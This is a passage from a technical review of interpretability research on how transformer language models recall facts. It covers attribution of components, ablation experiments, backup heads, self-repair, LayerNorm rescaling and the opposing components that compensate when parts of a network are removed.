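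How much credit the subject and relation sides get also depends on which alternative "Italy" is compared with. In the invented example, the subject side contributes 3 to the lead of "Italy" over "Spain", and the relation side contributes −1. For the lead over "Rome", the subject side contributes −1 and the relation side contributes 2. A researcher who compares only countries will conclude that the subject side alone is responsible for the recall.

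### Do newer models work the same way?

Later studies support the adding up of partial contributions more clearly than they support the division of labour found in Pythia. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They split the attention outputs by source token, much as Chughtai and colleagues had done. In the middle layers, attention mostly copied the subject's name to the last position, while the MLPs strongly promoted all three answers. These MLPs used the subject information that attention had delivered, whereas the direct effect of Pythia's MLPs hardly depended on the subject. Since Yan and Jia tracked only the subject and the correct answers, their results don't show whether the MLPs also promoted cities in other countries.

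Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested whether the contributions of two routes to recall add up. They used facts that change over time, such as the team Cristiano Ronaldo played for in a given year, and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Information about the year can reach the answer through the subject's tokens or by direct attention from the last position. They blocked either route or both, and measured how far the right answer's logit exceeded that of an answer for another year. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, the gains with each route open alone summed to within 5% of the gain with both open. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the sum fell 7% short.

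Each route alone improved the margin in 73% to 82% of the cases where at least one did. This is weaker than redundancy, because a route can improve the margin without making the right answer win. The subject route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for questions about political office, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams. The experiment shows that two sources of information about the year add up, but not that the network stores two copies of a fact.

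The same study suggests that the question affects what heads read from the subject more than "misfiring" implies. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when they changed the relation rather than the year. Removing what these heads carried from the subject's last token changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads with similar contributions. The prompts included five worked examples, which may have helped the models select the right kind of answer.

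### What the relation tokens know

In *Relation Also Knows* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues argued that the field had concentrated too much on the subject. They repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one MLP or attention output at the last relation token raised the right answer's probability by an average of 2.2 percentage points, against 0.06 or less at any other position. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the last relation token was also the end of the prompt, where everything relevant to the answer comes together. Their results from decoding the vector at that position are more informative. Possible answers accumulated among the top 50 decoded tokens until about layer 36 of 48, and blocking the MLPs reduced their number much more than blocking attention did.

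Other evidence suggests that relation tokens contribute to recall. Choe and colleagues found that when the subject is a single token, the relation token right after it becomes more important for recall. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) trained linear classifiers to tell which of five relations a text expressed, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The classifiers were about 90% accurate when given the full outputs of attention heads just before the answer, but only about 65% accurate when given the part of those outputs that came from the subject's last token.

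This does not show that the relation tokens store facts about particular subjects, because they come after the subject and attention may already have copied the answer to them. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation. When they blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head went back to favouring the same sports for everyone. Splitting a head's contribution by source token shows where the head read the information, which may not be where it originated.

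A method such as ROME changes the vector at the subject, so the relation heads keep their own contributions. After an edit that moves the Colosseum to France, the relation side still adds 2 to "Italy", but it would add a similar amount to "France", so it mostly supports countries in general rather than the old fact. The old fact could survive on the relation side only if attention had copied it there before the edited layer. A model might also still say "Italy" now and then because its relation heads favour some countries for every subject, and anyone who only counted correct answers would mistake this for memory.

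The additive account makes a clearer prediction about side effects. If some subject heads extract attributes regardless of the question, an attribute written into the subject's vector should also appear in answers to other questions. Liu and colleagues tested edited models on unrelated facts about the edited subject. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model ranked the correct answer above the newly inserted attribute in only 41.1% of cases. For example, giving the footballer Marco Reus British citizenship also changed the model's output about his wife.

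Their own method, which edits an MLP at the last relation token instead, raised this figure to 78.5%, but success on paraphrased prompts fell from 96.4% to 71.5%. The method also needed an extra constraint to protect other subjects. Without it, 35.1% of neighbouring subjects kept their correct answers, compared with 76.0% for ROME. Edits on the subject side tend to affect other questions about the same subject, while edits on the relation side tend to affect other subjects.

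### Components that lower the right answer

Contributions can also be negative. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) asked GPT-2 small for the capitals of 15 countries, using 15 different phrasings, and decoded the residual stream after every layer. The country's name emerged first, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. The probabilities of both dropped sharply in the last two layers.

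They traced much of this drop to the final layer. Most of its heads attended to the first token of the prompt and added common tokens such as "and" and "a", while its MLP pushed the stream towards a frequency-weighted average of all tokens. Undoing both effects raised the capital's probability from 5.53% to 25.93%. Lv and colleagues explain the suppression as a way to avoid confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily. They found it in every model they examined, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, though it was weaker when the prompt included worked examples.

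Yan and Jia's results suggest that the final layers don't always suppress the answer. In their two models, these layers raised the logits of the answers, especially those not yet given. Slightly earlier layers suppressed only the answers already given, which prevents repetition. In either case, a low final probability doesn't mean that the model failed to retrieve the fact.

### What attribution misses

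Direct logit attribution measures only what a component writes directly to the answer, which can leave out much of its effect. Niwa and colleagues took the signal that attention carried from the year to the last position in one prompt and inserted it into a prompt with a different year. This moved the gap between the two answers' logits 37% to 49% of the way towards its value in the first prompt. When they held the MLPs at the last position fixed, the same signal moved the gap by at most 1%. Attribution would therefore assign almost none of the signal's effect to the attention heads and nearly all of it to the MLPs that converted the signal into an answer.

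Attribution can also give a head too much credit. Lv and colleagues approximated the output of an MLP in GPT-2 small as a weighted sum of the outputs of the heads just before it, plus other terms. One head had a weight of −0.64, so the MLP cancelled about two thirds of what that head had written. Attribution would still count the head's contribution in full and assign the cancellation to the MLP.

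Decoding an output into probabilities can be even more misleading. In GPT-2 small, the capital starts to score higher than the country at the layer 10 MLP, but that MLP's output, decoded alone, gives both a probability of about zero. Many other tokens score higher in that output, which hides its effect on the gap between the capital and the country.

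## Ablation experiments: how much of a removed component's effect comes back

Researchers can use ablation to test predictions from direct logit attribution. If a head adds 1.26 to the logit of "Italy", removing it should lower that logit by at least 1.26. In such tests, the logit often fell by much less.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first observed the effect in a task that requires no stored facts. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and a model can find the answer by picking the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by an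 average of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Three heads near the end of the network had the largest positive direct effects on this margin. The researchers called them name movers because they attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whichever name they attended to. To check whether they had missed any heads of this kind, the researchers mean-ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This reduced the margin by only 5%.

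When Wang and colleagues searched the damaged network for heads with a direct effect, they found new ones and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like the name movers, two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subject of each clause. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this backup behavior. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

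Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured more closely how backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. On their prompts, the intact model's margin was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. That ratio would have been 1 if each head's contribution had not depended on the others.

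To test whether the rise in the backups' output rescued the answer, Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their original outputs. The margin dropped by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added. Something else in the network must have made up the rest once the backups could not respond.

Such backups are hard to spot in advance. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement of that component in the intact model. Their example is a network whose logits are

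z = base + [q + (1 − q) b] · w

where w is the contribution in question, b is the backup's activation, and q is 1 while the main heads work and 0 once they are gone. As long as q = 1, b cancels out of the formula, so neither its gradient nor its ablation reveals anything. At q = 0 it supplies all of w.

Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time. When comparing a documented backup with another head from GPT-2 small, it ranked the backup higher 94% of the time. The best attribution score computed from the intact model alone did so about two thirds of the time.

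### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied this question in factual recall. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 CounterFact prompts. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at the last position, using the resample ablation described earlier. They then measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

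For most prompts and layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. To measure it, they added up the changes in direct effect across everything downstream of the ablated attention layer k:

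CE(k) = Σ_{l>k} [DE′(a_l) − DE(a_l)] + Σ_{l≥k} [DE′(m_l) − DE(m_l)]

DE is a layer's direct effect in the intact run, and DE′ is its direct effect after the ablation. The first sum covers attention layers. The second covers MLPs and starts at k because the MLP comes after the attention in each layer. Suppose layer k contributed 2 to the logit of "Italy", and the later layers together contribute 1.4 more after it is ablated. The compensatory effect is then 1.4, or 70% of what was removed, and the logit falls by 0.6.

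McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored roughly 70% of the ablated layer's effect. For each ablated attention layer, they also fitted a line relating the direct effect to the compensatory effect across prompts. The slope was below 1 at every layer past the 13th, so on average the network did not recover the whole loss at those layers. The fit was tightest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance, a measure of how predictable the compensation was rather than how complete.

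When attention layer 23 was ablated, nearly all the compensation came from later MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less. Layer 23 is therefore also a poor example of one attention layer compensating for another. Increased contributions from later attention layers mattered more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

The developers had trained this model without any dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found the result puzzling because a network in ordinary use never loses a layer, so robustness to such a loss seems to waste parameters. They conjectured that gradient descent might occasionally break a component during training, which would favor networks that can cope.

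### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire layer is drastic, and CounterFact covers only one kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time and used general text from the Pile, the corpus on which the Pythia models were trained. They tested the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models on a million tokens, and other models, including Llama-7B, on fewer. Their definition of self-repair is

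self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, which the ablation reduces to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. The logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The other rows of this table use invented values to show what else can happen to the same head:

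| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the answer gains from the loss |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Breakage: later components also work less well |

A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model family they tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP layer after them, because the ablation also changes the final rescaling step.

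Individual tokens varied widely around these averages. In Pythia-410M, the same head could be repaired almost fully on one token, hardly at all on another, and more than fully on a third. One head's substantial direct effects showed no clear relationship to the loss from removing it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as "70% of every late head's effect comes back", fits the data. They were also wary of percentages, because a head with a direct effect of 0.01 would have a repaired share of about 3,000% if the logit happened to shift by 0.3.

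Some kinds of head seem to have no substitutes. Rushing and Nanda saw no obvious repair for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before, or for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They also noticed that the backup name movers of GPT-2 small, which act as backups on one narrow task, sometimes move names in the intact model when the text is more varied.

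### Does repair weaken as models grow?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the Mary-and-John task with six Pythia models. All six learned from the same data in the same order, so size is the main difference between them. In each model, the researchers silenced the heads that retrieve the right name, starting with the strongest, until these heads' direct contribution had fallen by roughly 0.8 logits. They then measured the margin on 2,000 new prompts. The last column follows from the other two:

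| Model | Direct contribution removed | Change in margin | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models ended up with a slightly larger margin than before the damage, while the two largest recovered only a third of the loss. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend when, instead of silencing the heads, they stored their weights at 4-bit precision, a technique used to make models cheaper to run. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily.

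The large models still had backups. In the 12-billion-parameter model, freezing the heads that responded most to the damage caused a further loss of 0.30 logits, even though the responses of all the remaining attention heads added up to a gain of only 0.07. A single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, whereas it took 34 heads to reach that share in the largest model. Gupta and colleagues suggest as an explanation that, with so many heads responding, some may work against others, but they did not test this.

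The trend may not hold for today's largest models or for facts, because the task was to copy a name from the prompt and the models had only up to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Size also cannot be the only factor, since the Chinchilla model recovered about 70% in its middle layers and a Pythia model of nearly the same size recovered 32%. The two experiments differ in the task, the unit removed and the method of removal, and any of these could help explain the gap.

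In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested newer models on factual material by asking Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. When the researchers weakened the signal in these neurons, 52 of the 81 downstream directions they tested shifted toward compensating for the loss. They had chosen directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion is weak evidence about the network as a whole. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the shifts to components that oppose the signal all the time, rather than to repair.

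Gong and colleagues extended their search for backups to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In all eight, adding the heads their method chose to incomplete sets of induction heads improved the sets more than adding random heads did. Their score only weakly predicted how much a given head would repair. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head, the correlation between the score and the measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

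### Activations that no text produces

Ablating part of a network may produce combinations of activations that no input would produce, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which vectors naturally lie within a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from its centre. They found similar departures from the natural range when they applied three common intervention methods to real networks.

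Some departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive, and these pathways may even produce the output the experimenter expected. A head that becomes important only after an ablation could be an example. *Explorations of Self-Repair* raises the possibility that many instances of self-repair are uninteresting by-products of pushing a model into unfamiliar states. This problem is hard to resolve because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, no one knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

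Controls can at least show that networks don't respond in the same way to every disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal caused and in how far it shifted the output. Removing the 16 best-matched sets did not expose the documented backups. When candidate heads were ranked by their growth after these removals, a true backup ranked above another head only 40% of the time, no better than guessing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for an image model. It compared ablations with disturbances of equal size that were unrelated to what the ablated block had computed, and found that the compensation depended on the content that was lost.

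Some correction also happens without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's outputs on ordinary text in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this effect cannot explain its backup heads.

The choice of prompts also matters. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), the effect of an ablation on familiar data was only weakly correlated (0.24) with its effect on unfamiliar kinds of data. The paper suggests that backup circuits may compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on others. If so, a fact that survives an ablation on a standard CounterFact prompt might be lost when the question is phrased unusually.

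### One source, several readers

Counting only changed answers can make a distributed fact look redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models that process images and text on images that contradict what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads that promote the learned answer changed many responses, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of the heads would not have changed the response. The paper counts this as redundancy. But removing a single head still lowered the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, which suggests that many heads contribute, each too little to decide the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, one head supplied 60.3% of the group's effect.

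Even genuine compensation in the logits does not show that the model stores a second copy of a fact. In the Mary-and-John task, the name movers and their backups both get "Mary" from the prompt, so no stored fact is involved. In the Chinchilla experiment, which did test facts, the compensating layer could likewise have used the same source as the ablated one. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers at the last position only, which left the subject's vector untouched. If attention layer 18 would normally have read "Italy" from the vector at "Colosseum", layer 20 could still read it from there.

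Their measure also provides little information about the early layers, which do most of the enrichment on the standard account. Ablating these layers at the last position had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and self-repair is defined as the recovery of a direct effect. To find a second copy of a fact, an experimenter would have to disable the weights that enrich the subject's vector and check whether the model still gives the right answer. In the closest experiment so far, Geva and colleagues knocked out ten consecutive early MLPs, which removed most of the subject-related words from the vector. Any backups at that stage could not make up for the loss of all ten MLPs, though they might be enough when only one is removed.

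## What does the compensating: dormant backups, weakened opposition or rescaling

Ablation experiments measure how much of a lost contribution is recovered, but the same 70% recovery can happen in three ways. A backup may take over the lost component's work, a component that was lowering the answer's score may lower it less, or the rescaling step at the end of the network may amplify whatever is left. The difference matters for stored facts because only a backup could be supplying "Italy" from a second source. Weaker opposition and rescaling just change how strongly the surviving signal reaches the output.

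All three can be at work in a single experiment. Gupta and colleagues broke down the loss on the Mary-and-John task as

H = D − R − B − N

where H is the fall in the margin, D is the direct contribution that the silenced heads no longer make, R is the opposition released by heads known to suppress the answer, B is the net change in every other head and MLP, and N is the effect of rescaling. After they silenced the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network made up 0.97 logits. R supplied 0.32 of this and B supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for N. Since B covers everything not on the list of suppressing heads, it would also include any MLP neuron that had been opposing the answer and relaxed. The true share of released opposition may therefore be larger than 0.32.

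### Rescaling

Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a scale factor proportional to the vector's length. In GPT-2 and Pythia this step is part of an operation called LayerNorm; newer models use a close relative with the same consequence. An ablation that shortens the vector also shrinks the divisor, so everything that remains gets larger. For a head with no later layers to respond to its loss, Rushing and Nanda derived the change in the correct logit as

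Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S and S′ are the scale factors before and after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that "Italy" has a logit of 15, that the head contributed 0.5 of it, and that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30, the second subtracts 0.51, and the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit and not just to the head's share. If the head had contributed only 0.1, the logit would have risen by about 0.2.

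This kind of repair cannot return an answer to first place, because it multiplies every token's logit by the same factor. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the damaged logit of "Italy", 14.5, by 1.02. If "Greece" has a logit of 14.7, it overtakes "Italy" after the ablation and stays ahead after the rescaling, by 14.99 to 14.79. An experimenter who tracks only the logit of "Italy" records a repair of 58%, while one who tracks its lead over "Greece" records none.

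The vector tends to shrink because the output of a head that strongly predicts the right token usually points in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in Pythia-160M that shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, S/S′ exceeded 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, they estimated that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They capped each token's share at between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and treat the result as a rough indication. They note that, because of the cap, the 30% average could partly reflect rescaling that outweighed the entire direct effect on 30% of tokens.

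Ahmad and colleagues put the contribution of rescaling at no more than 4.5%, but they measured something different. They took the one or two neurons that mattered most when a model judged a statement true or false, and replaced each neuron's output with its value on the opposite statement instead of deleting it. The new signal is about as strong as the old one, so there is no particular reason to expect the final vector to shrink, and with stronger versions of the swap it sometimes grew. Their 4.5% is also a share of the change in selected later neurons, not of a whole logit. Some of these neurons went from lowering the margin to raising it, which no positive scale factor can achieve. They accept that rescaling is a source of repair when researchers delete a component.

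Gong and colleagues deleted components of GPT-2 small and controlled for rescaling by holding every scale factor at its value in the intact model. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. This suggests that rescaling inflates the response to a deletion, but that these backup heads still respond without it.

### Opposition that weakens

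Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Italy" and a later neuron that responds to the head's output subtracts 1.4, for a net gain of 0.6. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Since the head's direct effect was 2, the network seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although no component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires the neuron to respond to the head itself. If an earlier component drove both, removing the head would leave the neuron's −1.4 in place, and the logit would fall by the full 2.

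Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, picked out the neuron that compensated most for the loss. On many tokens, this neuron had been lowering the correct logit and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole was usually raising that logit. In Llama-7B, the top compensating neuron of the layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated most varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer shift by small amounts that mostly cancel out, so a few neurons that strongly lower the correct logit would explain only part of the compensation.

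*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same pattern in attention head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7). This head attends to earlier occurrences of the token that the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. In the Mary-and-John task, the name movers make "Mary" the leading candidate, and 10.7 lowers its logit. Without the name movers' signal, 10.7 attends about equally to both names, so it lowers the logit of "Mary" by less.

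Copy suppression works only when the predicted token appears in the prompt, so it cannot explain self-repair on "The Colosseum is in the country of", which does not contain "Italy". For facts like this, the opposition must come from other components, such as the late MLPs that normally lowered the top token's logit in the Chinchilla model.

Weakening opposition helps explain why self-repair declined with size in the Pythia models. Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. Reduced suppression offset about 73% of the loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but little more than 10% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The small model had more suppression to release, since its suppressing heads normally lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large one. The other attention heads also compensated less in larger models. In a separate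 test with a loss of about 0.8 logits, they offset roughly 80% of the remaining loss in the smallest model and 9% in the largest.

### Turning the signal down in steps

A deletion compares a network with a component and the same network without it. It cannot show whether a later component switches on at some point or responds in proportion all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute, and set the key neuron's activation to

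a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. At a dose of λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at −1 it has the value from the other statement. For each later component, they measured how much it contributed to the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one, and fitted a line:

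contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is a component's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ measures its response to the signal. A component is called a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if γ is positive. For example, a neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has an own value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the signal is neutral, and it has almost no effect when the signal is reversed.

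Of the 81 later directions in the four models, 68 responded reliably to the key neurons. These were the 52 compensating directions, which are counterweights, and 16 relays. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A component that stayed inactive until most of the signal had gone would not follow such a line. However, the responses were not exactly linear. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements cut the squared error to about a quarter of the fitted line's, and most responses levelled off at doses beyond −1.

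Other evidence suggests that the opposition exists before any ablation. In all four models, the match between the key neurons' output weights and a later component's input weights predicted the relative size of that component's γ, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but not its sign. Patrawala and colleagues found a similar graded response between whole layers on ordinary text. The next layer partly reverses what a layer writes to the residual stream, and the reversal grows roughly linearly with the strength of the write.

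The dose view may explain some of the noise in earlier studies, because two experiments that ablate the same component can disturb it by very different amounts. If an experimenter replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a random statement with the same verdict, the dose stays near 1 and almost nothing happens. A statement with the opposite verdict puts the dose near −1, which reverses the signal. Mean ablation is neutral on average but not on each prompt. In GPT-2 small, it pushed the dose for one name mover outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, and for another on only 8%.

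One or two key neurons carry more than half of the verdict, which is evidence for a kind of compact storage. The key neuron in Llama-3-8B promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "False". But it does this for statements on any subject, so it carries the verdict rather than a specific fact, such as the Colosseum being in Italy. The verdict also has other support, since the average margin stayed positive in all four models when the key neurons took their values from the opposite statement.

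### Searching for backups

The search method of Gong and colleagues, conditional co-ablation, compares each candidate's importance before and after a loss. For a candidate u and a removed set of heads S, the score is

score(u) = E(effect of removing u once S is gone) − E(effect of removing u from the intact model)

E is the average squared change in the logits, after subtracting any shift common to all tokens and weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. The subtraction discounts components that were important all along.

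Measuring a head's importance only in the damaged network would not have been enough to identify the backups. In GPT-2 small, that measure ranked a documented backup above another head 76% of the time (an AUC of 0.758), compared with 94% for the change in importance between the intact and damaged networks.

Real backups are easier to detect than the perfectly dormant one in Gong and colleagues' proof. Even without ablation, the heads whose output strength varied with that of the name movers across prompts included most of the backups (AUC 0.93). Attention to the correct name identified backups even better (AUC 0.96), but using it requires knowing how the task works. Head 10.6, a documented backup, attends strongly to "Mary" in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the margin. It adds 0.21 after the name movers are removed.

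To test whether the heads they had found repair the damage, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight top-scoring heads at their intact outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, even though only four of the eight were documented backups. This shows that the change in these heads matters, but not that they are backups, because freezing an opponent at its intact output also lowers the margin. The opponent's full penalty remains after the signal has gone. The eight heads ranked highest by the best intact-model score included no documented backups, yet freezing them lowered the margin by 1.36.

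Removing heads instead of freezing them distinguishes backups from weakened opponents. In the damaged network, removing a backup should lower the margin, while removing an active opponent should raise it. By this test, the documented backups do help. Removing one lowered the margin by an average of 0.05 in the intact network and 0.10 once the name movers had been removed.

### Rival accounts or the same heads?

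Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already there. They tested this on GPT-2 small too, varying the signal in two name movers. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that this signal could reach, seven followed the dose law, all with a negative γ. They class five of the seven as backups, so some heads count as backups in one account and as counterweights in the other.

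The labels are compatible because a negative γ means only that a component's contribution rises as the signal weakens. Whether it opposes the answer in the intact model depends on the sum of own and γ. Two rows of this table use fitted values from Mistral-7B, and the middle row is invented:

| Component | Own | γ | Intact model | Neutral dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that opposes the answer | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 |
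| Perfectly dormant backup | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Attention direction that already helps | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

All three are counterweights by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, but only the top one fits the description of released opposition. A straight line rules out a backup with a threshold, but it doesn't rule out one whose contribution grows gradually, as happens in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average damage from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not exclude components that have almost no link to the signal until an ablation activates them.

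In the intact GPT-2 small, some compensating components support the answer and others oppose it. Head 10.7 is an opponent and has the strongest response, with a γ of −0.89, seven times the next largest. The eight documented backups together already raised the margin before any damage, so as a group they were neither opponents nor fully dormant. Removing the name movers raised the contribution of the 133 other heads, which include 10.7, from −0.77 to 0.39, about the same increase as for the backups.

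The two methods also favour different components. Gong and colleagues' score depends on the size of an effect, not its sign, so an opposing component whose effect weakens from −0.8 to −0.4 would tend to get a negative score. By contrast, many of the directions that Ahmad and colleagues selected in the four larger models opposed the verdict.

The methods give different results for head 10.6, the example of a nearly dormant backup. In the main test by Ahmad and colleagues, the head's γ was too small to distinguish from zero, although the head passed when they used a different reference value. They swapped the signal in two name movers and measured the head's total effect, whereas Gong and colleagues zeroed three name movers and measured its direct effect. Either difference could explain the result.

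### Why networks compensate at all

Rescaling needs no special explanation, since it follows from dividing by the vector's length. Backups and opponents do need one.

Dropout is the obvious candidate for the cause of backup heads. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on the Mary-and-John task increased the self-repair of head 9.9, one of the name movers, linearly at first and then with an abrupt change. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit had produced more backup heads, but it did not test this. Dropout cannot be necessary, since the Chinchilla model repaired itself despite being trained without it. McGrath and colleagues suggested breakages during training as the cause instead, but no measurements support this.

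Dropout may make opposition between layers less likely. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic cancellation between adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Phi, and suggest dropout as a possible reason. Because dropout makes the previous layer's output less reliable during training, a layer may be less likely to learn to cancel it. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

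Training produces opposition early in many models. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent cancellation after 5% of training, but by 21% it had appeared in the middle layers, and it kept growing stronger. Ahmad and colleagues found the same opposition in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

One use of opposition may be to correct overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value in the middle of the network and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. Gupta and colleagues propose that small models overshoot and then correct, and that larger ones need less correction. During training, the strength of the suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot, which is consistent with the proposal but doesn't prove it.

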